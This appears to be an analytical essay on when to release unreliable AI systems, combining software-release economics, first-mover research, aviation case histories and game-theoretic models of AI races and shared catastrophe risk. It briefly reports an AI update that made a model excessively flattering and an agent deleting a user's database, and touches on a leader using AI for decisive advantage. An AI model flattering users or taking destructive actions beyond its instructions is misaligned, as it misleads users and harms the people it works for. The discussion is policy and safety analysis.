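Under the classic rule, a firm stops testing when it releases the software. Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, show that a firm's costs are lowest if its testers keep working after release, while users also report bugs. They expect users to be less efficient at finding bugs than professional testers. If the firm released the software immediately, users could start helping sooner, but each bug a customer finds harms the firm's reputation and adds the cost of a repair.

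Users are less skilled than testers at finding bugs, but they can make up for it because there are so many of them. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) models the rate at which users find any given bug as the number of users, times the share who send reports, times the rate at which each of those finds it. Suppose a program has 10,000 users, a fifth of whom send reports, and each of these has a 0.01% chance of finding a particular bug in a given week. Together they find about 20% of the remaining bugs each week, twice as many as the testers in the earlier example. Users also run the software on combinations of equipment and programs that no laboratory has. According to a 2002 memo from Microsoft's chief executive, quoted in the paper, error reports helped the company eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP.

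More bug reporting by users is often a reason to release software earlier, but August and Niculescu find that it can also justify delay. If bugs seriously harm a firm's reputation, the firm gains from having many users who report them, because it can fix them sooner. But staff must read each report, judge how serious it is and pass it to the right developers, and users' reports take more work than those of the firm's own testers. Recognising a duplicate alone can take more than 20 minutes. If reports are expensive to process, unhappy users cost the firm little, and users find bugs slowly compared with its testers, the firm may do better to find more of the bugs itself before release. In their numerical examples, though, changing the share of users who send reports moves the release date by only about 5% at most.

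How long a product will be on sale can matter more. August and Niculescu show that when users contribute little to finding bugs and the sales period is shorter than some threshold, it can be best for a firm to release the product as soon as it is good enough for anyone to adopt. AI developers often replace a model within months, so they may have a reason to release early even without a rival.

### Repairing a model

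Models of software release usually assume that a repair removes one defect and creates no others. Huang and Lyu state this assumption explicitly. In *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time*, accepted in 2024, Saxena, Kumar and colleagues still assume that firms remove faults as soon as they detect them and that patches cost almost nothing. These assumptions are optimistic even for ordinary software. A Windows update, for example, once deleted users' files. August and Niculescu also assume perfect repairs, but argue that their results would hold as long as most repairs work.

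Engineers can usually trace a fault in an ordinary program to particular lines of code and change them. But a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts together, so retraining it to correct one answer may alter others. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering.

Under the release rule, the release date depends on how often repairs create new defects. If every second repair creates one, the number of defects falls half as fast, and the firm in the first example reaches 20 defects after 32 weeks instead of 16. If every repair creates one, the number never falls, and the firm must either release the system with its defects or not release it.

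The reliability scores that Rabanser and colleagues measured for AI models rose only a little over two years, although lasting repairs should make each generation more dependable than the one before. One possible explanation is that developers correct the faults people report while similar ones remain. For example, a developer might fix an agent so that it handles one rewording of a request and later find that it fails on another. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared different models instead of testing one model before and after a repair. At least some of the improvements must have lasted, though, because the scores did rise.

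Fixes to a model are also harder to confirm. A conventional program normally gives the same output for the same input, so one test can show that a fix works for a particular case. A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a fault still appears in 5% of attempts after a supposed fix, a tester who tries 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no failure (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The tester would need 59 clean attempts to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to that wording of the task and that version of the system.

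Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by fixing the ordinary software around the model. Training a model to follow instructions more often would make another incident like Replit's deleted database less likely, but an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, even if it badly misreads its instructions. This restriction should also keep working when the model changes. However, it works only for harmful actions that a program can recognise and block, and it may also stop the agent from doing something useful. For example, no permission setting can prevent a model from giving bad medical advice while still allowing it to give good advice.

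### Errors that nobody reports

Users are good testers of software that crashes, because they can hardly miss a crash and the program can often report it automatically. An AI system may instead produce a wrong answer that looks right. A lawyer who checks a made-up citation will discover that the case doesn't exist, but a patient may never find out that a chatbot explained a test result incorrectly. Ordinary software has silent faults too, and August and Niculescu point out that security breaches can go undetected without interrupting the system. Silent faults are probably more common in AI, because people often ask a model questions they can't answer themselves.

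In August and Niculescu's terms, a silent error lowers each user's chance of finding the defect, so even a huge number of users may not find it quickly. The firm may also lose less goodwill, because customers don't complain about errors they haven't noticed. If the goodwill it keeps outweighs the learning it loses, the firm has more reason to release early, even though its users are poor testers.

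Users can also approve of a fault. OpenAI said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Unlike a crash report, which is evidence that something went wrong, a favourable rating may mean only that the answer was pleasant to read. User testing suits coding tools better because users can see whether a program runs, although a security flaw in it may stay hidden for years.

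Even prompt reports help only future users, because a patch does not undo the harm a defect has already done. The release rule includes that harm in the cost of a late repair. This works well enough for a billing error that the firm can refund, but badly for an injury or a leaked medical record. Awasthi and Chaudhary note that if late repairs cost very much compared with the system's usefulness, the best choice under the rule is not to use the system at all. A firm that counts only the cost of repairing the model will not reach that conclusion, however serious the harm to others.

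### When the defects do not run out

The classic rule also depends on defects becoming scarcer as testers find them, which is often roughly true of ordinary software. Huang and Lyu use records from a military command-and-control program in which testers removed 136 faults in 21 weeks. After three and a half years, the total had reached only 188.

The number of faults is a crude measure of a product's reliability. Deiva Preetha and Ramasamy (2016), in *Importance of Release Time Determination for Success in Software Development Projects*, explain that a product with many faults may seldom fail, while one with a few faults in its most heavily used parts may fail often. They prefer to base the release decision on how often the product fails. Failure frequency suits AI better than a fault count, since it is hard to say whether a model that misreads a thousand differently worded requests has one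 defect or a thousand.

A falling failure rate may not last either, because people keep giving general-purpose models new tasks and attackers keep looking for new weaknesses. Suppose new tasks and attacks add three defects a week to the program in the first example. Testers who find a tenth of the remaining defects each week could then never get the number below 30, so they would never reach 20, the stopping point under the classic rule. Roy and Bagchi's advice to continue testing after release fits such a system better.

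A firm can check whether more testing is likely to make its system more reliable by counting the new kinds of failure its testers find each week. If the number is falling while the testers work just as hard, testing is still helping. If it stays flat, another month of the same tests will probably change little, and the firm may learn more from a different kind of test or a limited release.

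## How much is it worth to be first?

Under the decision rule, a large enough benefit from being first can justify fielding almost any system. Business researchers have tried for decades to measure that benefit by comparing firms that opened a market with firms that followed. Early studies found a large advantage, but many left out the pioneers that failed.

### How an early start can pay

An early start is valuable if it gives a firm something that rivals cannot easily get later. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) describes three such gains. The firm can learn to make the product better or more cheaply, and perhaps patent what it learns. It can acquire scarce inputs, such as the best sites. And its customers may find it expensive to leave once they have trained staff on the product or built other systems around it. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery,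 1998) also discusses network effects, which make a product such as a messaging service more valuable to each user as others join. Developers who release an AI system early also gain usage data that rivals lack until they release their own, but the data helps only if the developers can use it to make lasting repairs.

Unreliability reduces some of these gains more than others. A firm that has bought the best site keeps it even if its product works badly. But customers are unlikely to build their work around a product that fails every day, so an early release may not lock them in. The gain that depends least on quality is acquiring inputs before rivals do, but Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First Mover Advantage* notes that this seldom gives a firm a large advantage in practice. Advanced AI chips may be an exception while they are scarce.

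### What followers gain

A follower can avoid much of what the pioneer spent on research and on teaching customers what the product is for. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites work by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's costs and had copied 60% of such innovations within four years. A study of 46 major innovations found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86.

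Followers also decide with better information. Early in a market, nobody knows which design customers will want, so the pioneer has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it may be stuck with factories, staff and contracts that suit the wrong design. When the pioneer's product is unreliable, the follower also learns from its failures without suffering the consequences.

A new generation of technology can wipe out a lead. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2016 study of European mobile phone companies. The pioneers of 2G networks had larger market shares and higher profits than their followers, but lost both advantages when 3G arrived. AI developers release new generations far more often than phone companies do.

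### How often pioneers keep their lead

Many of the early studies used PIMS, a database in which firms described their own businesses. Pioneers in the database had an average market share of about 29%, and about half of them led their markets. But the database included only surviving firms, and 52% of those called themselves pioneers. A firm that had dominated a market for decades could easily come to believe that it had created the market.

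In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) used old books and magazines to find out who had really been first in each market. In disposable diapers, for example, the pioneer was Chux in 1950, eleven years before Pampers. Across 36 product categories, 47% of pioneers had failed, meaning they no longer sold the product under their original brand. Only 11% still led the market. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting the failures as zero.

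Leaving out the failures would have nearly doubled that figure, because the 53% of pioneers that survived had an average share of 19%, and 0.53 × 19 is about 10. The omission of failed pioneers therefore explains roughly half of the difference between Golder and Tellis's result and the roughly 30% in earlier studies. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the rest to earlier researchers mistaking later entrants for pioneers.

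Golder and Tellis also examined "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. These firms had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. Only 8% had failed, and their average share was 28%. Golder and Tellis suggest that firms consider letting others go first.

But the comparison is unfair to pioneers. It counts every pioneer, including those that failed, but counts a firm as an early leader only if it has already succeeded. Followers that entered early and failed appear in neither group. The study shows that pioneers fail often, but it can't show that they fail more often than followers.

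Lieberman and Montgomery objected to Golder and Tellis's treatment of Xerox as a late entrant to the copier market. 3M already sold a machine that used coated paper, but Xerox could equally be called the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Lieberman and Montgomery also report a statistical review by Vanderwerf and Mahon of 90 tests from 22 studies. It found no significant effect from leaving out failed firms, but large effects from other choices of method, such as measuring success by market share. Studies that made all four of the choices the reviewers suspected of causing bias had a 99% chance of finding an advantage, compared with 8% for studies that made none.

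Profit would be a better measure than market share, but there is less evidence on it. One large study found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Even the early advantage may reflect the quality of the firms, because a firm with better engineers may enter a market sooner and also make more money in it. Lieberman, who has followed this research for four decades, told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though being first is better in some circumstances.

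These figures allow a rough estimate of *F*. In the markets that Golder and Tellis could date, pioneers led for a median of five years but an average of 12, because a few led for a very long time. If leadership is worth $10 million a year, the median gain is $50 million and the average gain is $120 million. A risk-neutral firm should use the average, though it will probably gain much less. Golder and Tellis accept that a small chance of long dominance may justify the risk.

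They are less forgiving of firms that cut corners to be first. In a later book, excerpted by MarketingProfs, they write that companies that stake everything on speed too often rush out incomplete, inferior and flawed products.

### The Comet

The British manufacturer de Havilland built the first jet airliner, the Comet, which entered service with the state airline BOAC in May 1952. American firms dominated the market for propeller airliners, and Britain hoped to overtake them by moving to jets first. The Comet flew about 50% faster than its propeller-driven rivals, and in late 1952 even Pan American placed an order for a larger version.

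In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet flights. Engineers made about 60 modifications to deal with every cause they could think of, such as an engine fire, and the airline resumed service on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

Investigators at Farnborough then put a complete Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure, as happens on every flight. Within weeks the cabin burst from metal fatigue, the growth of small cracks under repeated loads. The aircraft in the tank had gone through about 3,000 pressure cycles, including its real flights. The one lost off Elba had made about 1,300 flights, and the one lost near Naples only about 900.

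In de Havilland's tests, one section of the cabin withstood more than 16,000 cycles, which seemed to leave a huge margin. But engineers had earlier pressurised that section to twice its normal load, which stretched the metal around the openings and made it more resistant to fatigue than the cabins of aircraft in service. The company had good reason to believe its results, but they overstated how long those cabins would last.

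The 1952 launch therefore fails the knowledge test. De Havilland had a competitive motive and could have waited, since airlines had other aircraft, but it did not knowingly accept a fatal flaw. The return to service in March 1954 comes closer to meeting the test. By then everyone involved knew that a Comet had broken up and that nobody had established why. BOAC and the government had an obvious interest in preserving the British lead, although that doesn't prove they resumed flights for that reason.

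The redesigned Comet 4 began the first transatlantic jet service in October 1958, three weeks before Pan American started flying the Boeing 707. By then the lead was worth little. De Havilland built about 110 Comets of all kinds, while Boeing sold more than 850 civilian 707s and Douglas sold 556 DC-8s. Both American companies had been able to read the British inquiry's findings about fatigue for free.

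The crashes may not have been the main reason for Boeing's success. The 707 carried roughly twice as many passengers as the Comet 4, so it might have won even if no Comet had crashed. In that case, the flaw only shortened a lead that de Havilland would have lost anyway. Either way, the passengers and crew suffered the worst losses, though they had no part in the competition.

### The Tu-144

The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, made its first test flight on 31 December 1968, two months before the British-French Concorde. In June 1973 a Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show, killing the six people on board and eight on the ground. Aeroflot nevertheless put the Tu-144 into service in December 1975, carrying mail and freight, less than a month before Concorde carried its first paying passengers.

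Passenger flights between Moscow and Alma-Ata began in November 1977 and carried a little over 3,000 people on 55 flights. Aeroflot stopped them when an improved version of the aircraft caught fire on a test flight in May 1978 and two of the crew died. The version in service used a lot of fuel because its engines needed afterburners to stay supersonic, and its cabin was extremely loud. A widely cited Russian count gives 226 failures, 80 of them in the air, in 181 hours of service. Most were evidently minor, since no passenger died.

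The passenger service meets the knowledge test well. Officials had seen the aircraft's faults during almost two years of freight flights, and they limited it to one return trip a week. They could also have waited, because ordinary jets already flew the route. The competitive motive is harder to establish, because Concorde had already been carrying passengers for 21 months and the Soviet Union could no longer be first. Prestige probably mattered more. The freight service of December 1975 is a better example of fielding early to beat a rival, and it put only the crew and people on the ground at risk.

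The Soviet Union won only a place in the record books by flying a supersonic airliner first. The Soviet and Anglo-French programmes had competed for a commercial market that hardly existed. Concorde flew until 2003, but only the British and French national airlines ever operated it regularly, and the two governments never recovered its development costs. The profitable market was for large subsonic jets such as the Boeing 747, which first flew in February 1969.

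### Why some military leads last

A military that fields a new weapon first can lose its lead when rivals copy it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the length of the lead depends on how much money and organisational change the innovation requires. Money matters most for expensive equipment with no civilian version. Organisational change includes new training, new career paths and a new idea of what the force is for. The more an innovation requires, the fewer states can adopt it and the longer the first mover stays ahead.

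Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required relatively little reorganisation, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did. Aircraft carriers require money and decades of practice, and very few navies have mastered them. The theory also explains why the first to own a technology may not benefit from it. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan learned to use carriers more effectively.

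In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli gave another reason why modern weapons are hard to copy. An advanced fighter has so many interacting parts that a small mismatch between them can ruin its performance. Engineers learn to avoid such mismatches over years of work, and much of what they learn is never written down, so stolen plans are not enough. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships within a few years, but China struggled for much longer to build an equal of the American F-22, despite extensive spying. The Tu-144 is consistent with this argument, since Soviet agents had obtained Concorde documents in the 1960s.

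Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, puts more weight on how leads disappear. Reviewing a book by the strategist Andrew Krepinevich, he describes military history as a game of catch-up in which rivals soon adopt whatever works. But his main modern example suggests that catching up can take a long time. The United States demonstrated precision-guided warfare in the Gulf War of 1991, and more than thirty years later Overy judges its lead over China and Russia to be "slender at best". A shorter lead can be enough to win a campaign. Germany's combination of tanks and aircraft defeated France in six weeks in 1940, before the Allies had learned to match it, though Germany still lost the war.

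Some parts of AI are easier to copy than others. A trained model is a file, and whoever obtains it gets all its abilities at once, including those that nobody can explain. A stolen blueprint of a jet engine gives a thief less. But the chips that train and run models are among the hardest products to copy. Organisational change is also slow, so an army that has reorganised itself around AI may stay ahead of one that only has an equally good model.

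### How long AI leads last

One way to measure a lead in AI is by how long it takes for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to match the leader's. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model's score and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

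The lag depends on when one measures it. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and fell another day behind with each day that passed. Other estimates are somewhat longer:

| Source | Estimated lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by length of task | about 4.4 months |
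| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that the usual figures may understate the lead. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, but can't easily tune it to questions they have never seen. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But a leading company's closest rival usually sells a closed model too, so the lead over that rival could be shorter than any figure in the table.

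Being first is worth much less when the lead is this short. In the invented example, leadership worth $10 million a year would bring $50 million over five years but only about $2.5 million over three months. A three-month lead would cut the firm's total gain from fielding now from $27 million to $12.75 million, and the firm would do better to wait if it bore more than about a third of the harm.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) makes a similar argument about countries. He says governments that drop safety rules to get ahead in AI give up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears in months. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures are now old, and a gap in scores doesn't show how many months one country is ahead. The later measurements still support his main point, since a lead of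 a few months is short in both business and war.

But a leader can renew a short lead. The AI newsletter Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up". Its author still pays for the best model, though open ones have improved. A company that is always three months ahead can earn a premium every month for years. But to justify fielding a particular system early, the company must show that doing so helps it stay ahead, not just that staying ahead is valuable.

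A firm or army that uses AI without developing it is in a different position. Two banks that buy the same model have no lead over each other in AI, so any advantage must come from how they use it. A short lead in models can be a reason to field them quickly. If an army takes a year to approve a new model, its rival may have an equally good one before its own soldiers can use theirs. According to the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the Department of War's strategy calls for deploying new models within 30 days. That would leave about two months of a 93-day lead, which may not be long enough to gain anything.

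### Could a three-month lead be decisive?

All of these estimates assume that a three-month lead will stay as valuable as it is now. It might become much more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if AI improved fast enough, the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate the world, before the next one caught up.

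Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and that AI makes research ten times as fast once it reaches a certain level. In the three months after the leader reaches that level, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. If each developer's speed depends only on its own AI, the follower stays three months behind by the calendar, but by the time it reaches the same level, the gap between their AIs has grown from three months of progress at the old pace to 30.

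Whether a three-month lead would be decisive depends on what the leader could do in that time that the follower could not later undo. The leader might, for example, disable the follower's computers or secure most of the world's advanced chips. If it did neither and progress then slowed, the follower would catch up three months later.

The acceleration may also be smaller than ten-fold. If half of the time in AI research goes on experiments that better AI cannot shorten, research can never become more than twice as fast. The leader would then gain at most six months' worth of progress before the follower reached the same level. Better AI might raise this limit by finding ways to run fewer or cheaper experiments. The follower might also catch up faster by stealing the leader's model or learning from its published work.

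In a Harvard student debate that the Belfer Center summarised in March 2026, one side used the possibility of a decisive advantage to defend American policy, arguing that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. The other side replied that speed does not by itself produce security. A developer can also use AI to speed up its own research without fielding it outside the company. Releasing it early may bring in money and data for more research, but it also lets rivals use the same system to speed up theirs. A developer that expected its AI to win the race might therefore do better to keep it private.

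## How does a rival change the decision?

Two rivals may each field a system sooner than they would without competition, to keep the other from fielding one first. Economists call this preemption. Both can end up worse off than if they had waited, even though neither has made a mistake.

### Moving earlier until the prize is gone

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed preemption in a 1985 paper on the adoption of new technology. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, summarises this line of work as showing that competition brings the adoption date forward until being first is worth no more than being second.

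Suppose two firms are developing similar systems that will work well in month 12. The first to field its system gains $30 million and the other gains nothing. Fielding a system early leads to more failures, which cost the firm $5 million for each month before month 12. If one firm plans to wait until month 12, the other can field its system in month 11, pay $5 million and still gain the $30 million. The first firm would then rather move in month 10, and its rival in month 9. They keep moving earlier until month 6, when failures would cost the winner the full $30 million. If both had waited until month 12, with an even chance of winning, each could have expected $15 million.

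The total harm is larger if other people bear part of it. If the winner's $5 million a month is half of the harm, going six months early does $60 million of harm in all. If it is only a quarter as large as the harm, because the firm now pays $2.5 million out of every $10 million, the firms will go a full 12 months early and do $120 million of harm. In this simple race

total harm = *F*/*s*

where *F* is the prize and *s* is the deployer's share of the loss. A firm that escapes part of the cost does not end up richer, because competition makes it spend the saving on going even earlier.

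A rival changes the date only if it can field a system early. If it could not field anything before month 9, the leader could wait until just before then and would keep about half of the prize. A clear lead therefore gives a firm time to make its system more reliable. Tan also cites a 2002 study by Weeds, which found that rivals may both hold back when a technology is uncertain enough.

### How safe can the leader afford to be?

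*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how careful to be rather than when to finish. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of succeeding and a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

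A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team considers a rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *q*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *q* − Δ. Winning in this way is worth almost *q* − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *q*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore gives up if

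*q*(1 − *e*) ≥ *q* − Δ

which simplifies to *q* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is larger than *e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 40%, and if it is 0.3 or less, the leader can afford complete safety. The follower makes the leader take these risks without ever building anything itself. (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe later used enmity to study when a laggard, the competitor that is behind, will take more risk than the leader.)

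The number of teams and what they know also matter. The table shows the chance of disaster under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. When *μ* is larger, capability matters more in deciding the winner, so a team gains less by cutting safety.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
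| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

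Information also raises the risk, which is more surprising. In the second row, teams that know nothing about their capabilities stay completely safe, because a small cut in safety is unlikely to decide the race. Once they know every team's capability, they can see when the race is close, and the leader of a close race has to cut safety to stay ahead. A leader with a big lead can still be completely safe, but it would have been safe without the information. The last row shows that when enmity is low, though, it is safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own, because a weak team no longer takes risks to beat an even weaker rival.

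These results depend on each team choosing once, without being able to respond to the others. Real firms can watch one another and change course, which gives them a way to hold back together.

### When both sides can hold back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can race at top speed or show restraint by staying level with safety knowledge. Either course is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone.

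Suppose that at top speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 10% a year, while its rival's progress lowers it by 5%. Safety knowledge advances at half that speed. Both firms' profits then grow by 5% a year if they race and by 2.5% if they keep to the pace of safety knowledge. Assume also that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the firms are ahead of safety knowledge.

If that risk is below 2.5% a year, restraint cannot last. Racing adds 2.5 percentage points to yearly growth, which is worth more to the firms than the risk costs them. (The firms count only their own profits, so society may disagree.)

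If the risk is between 2.5% and 5%, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Both firms would prefer to hold back together, but a firm whose rival will race regardless loses 5 percentage points of growth by halving its own speed, which is more than the risk it avoids.

If the risk is above 5%, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that always races, because the time before the rival catches up would be safe.

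Some AI executives talk as if they were in the middle range. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Such statements are weak evidence, since an executive risks little by favouring a pause that depends on everyone else.

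In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, restraint also has to begin before the leader gets too far ahead of safety knowledge. After that, the wait for safety to catch up is so long and dangerous that the leader prefers to keep racing. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint easier to sustain.

Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress. Suppose each firm sees its rival's capabilities only when the rival deploys them, a year after developing them. A firm that secretly races for that year gains a lead equal to six months of progress at top speed before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead if both then race.

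The greater the danger, the longer the delay that restraint can survive. In the example, with future profits discounted at 6% a year, restraint can survive a delay of up to about six years if the risk of disaster is 3%, but only about 14 months if the risk is 2.6%. Above the 5% cutoff, it can survive any delay. If everything in the example happened ten times as fast, the six-year limit would shrink to about seven months and the 14-month limit to about six weeks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment.

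This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals usually raises the risk. The teams in their model cannot respond to one another, so they can use the information only to judge when cutting safety will benefit them. In the newer model, a firm that knows it is being watched also knows that if it speeds up, its rival will too. Whether openness helps therefore depends partly on how early it comes. Announcing a narrow lead just before both sides make a final decision could still do harm.

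### Stopping for good

In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing its technology can never start again. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which it would stop if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Competition can still push the technology further than a single firm would take it.

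If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the first to stop loses ground while the danger continues. Long enough delays make it an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes. But the delay may have to be very long. In one of the paper's numerical examples, racing leads to disaster after one period on average, and never stopping becomes an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 periods on average to notice that a rival has stopped.

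Fudenberg and Koh next consider a more dangerous case, in which each firm thinks its rival might never stop. Using the same numbers, suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes three periods on average to arrive, the firms can still both stop at once. If it takes one period, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because a firm loses little by continuing until its rival has proved that it will stop, and so neither stops. If news takes less than about half a period, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first will soon get a response. Improving a poor monitoring system could therefore make matters worse before it makes them better.

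People go on using fielded systems after development stops, so the assumption that the danger ends at that point fits these systems badly. If the danger remains, stopping prevents only the extra danger from further progress. Suppose another year of development would raise the yearly risk of disaster by half a percentage point, and firms discount future profits at 5% a year. If the existing risk is 5% a year, they continue when that progress would raise profits by more than 5%. If the existing risk is 20%, a gain of just over 2% is enough. Firms that already face a high risk have less future profit to protect, so they accept additional risk more readily.

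### The prize and the shared harm

A firm in a race has two reasons to go too fast. It may win something at its rivals' expense, and it bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much each reason matters. In Gan's model, three AI labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that gets there early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three.

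Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a rule gave all three the same research share, set to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe along the way would fall from 75% to 6%.

These numbers come from an illustrative calibration. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither is a finding. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose the speed in the scenario. The model's contribution is the comparison with 69 months. Taking 69 months would also be close to a halt, since the labs would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on making AI more capable. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, they would take 30 months and the chance of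 a catastrophe would be 47%.

Competition increases the reduction in risk a lab requires before it will accept another month of delay. The three labs discount the future by 0.25% a month, so together they would accept a month's delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A single lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it requires a reduction of 0.75 points. Fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3. A racing lab therefore rejects delays whose benefit to the three labs together would be many times the loss from waiting.

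Gan finds that removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first has to count all of the danger it adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of winning. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, so whether the contest is the main cause depends on the assumed level of danger.

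In the calibration, a lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. Gan notes that the White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it would not slow the race in the model.

### When a bigger disaster deters nobody

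In Tan's model, the extreme case, two sides are about to deploy a powerful AI. The first to deploy wins everything if its system works, but if the system fails, both sides suffer the same disaster.

Suppose the system costs $10 billion to deploy and is worth $50 billion if it works. There is a 20% chance that it fails and costs each side $200 billion. Deploying it is then worth

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10

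or an expected loss of $10 billion. If the rival deploys the same system instead, the side that waited expects to lose $40 billion, because it faces the same disaster without any chance of the prize. Each side therefore prefers to deploy a system that it expects to lose money on. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it covers every system worth between $12.5 billion and $62.5 billion.

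A worse disaster does not deter deployment. If it costs each side $400 billion, deploying means an expected loss of $50 billion and letting the rival deploy means a loss of $80 billion. Going first is still $30 billion better, because the expected cost of the disaster is the same whichever side deploys. But a worse disaster makes more systems unprofitable, so the suicide region extends to systems worth up to $112.5 billion. Tan points out that a nuclear standoff is different because waiting preserves the peace, so a worse war is a stronger reason not to strike.

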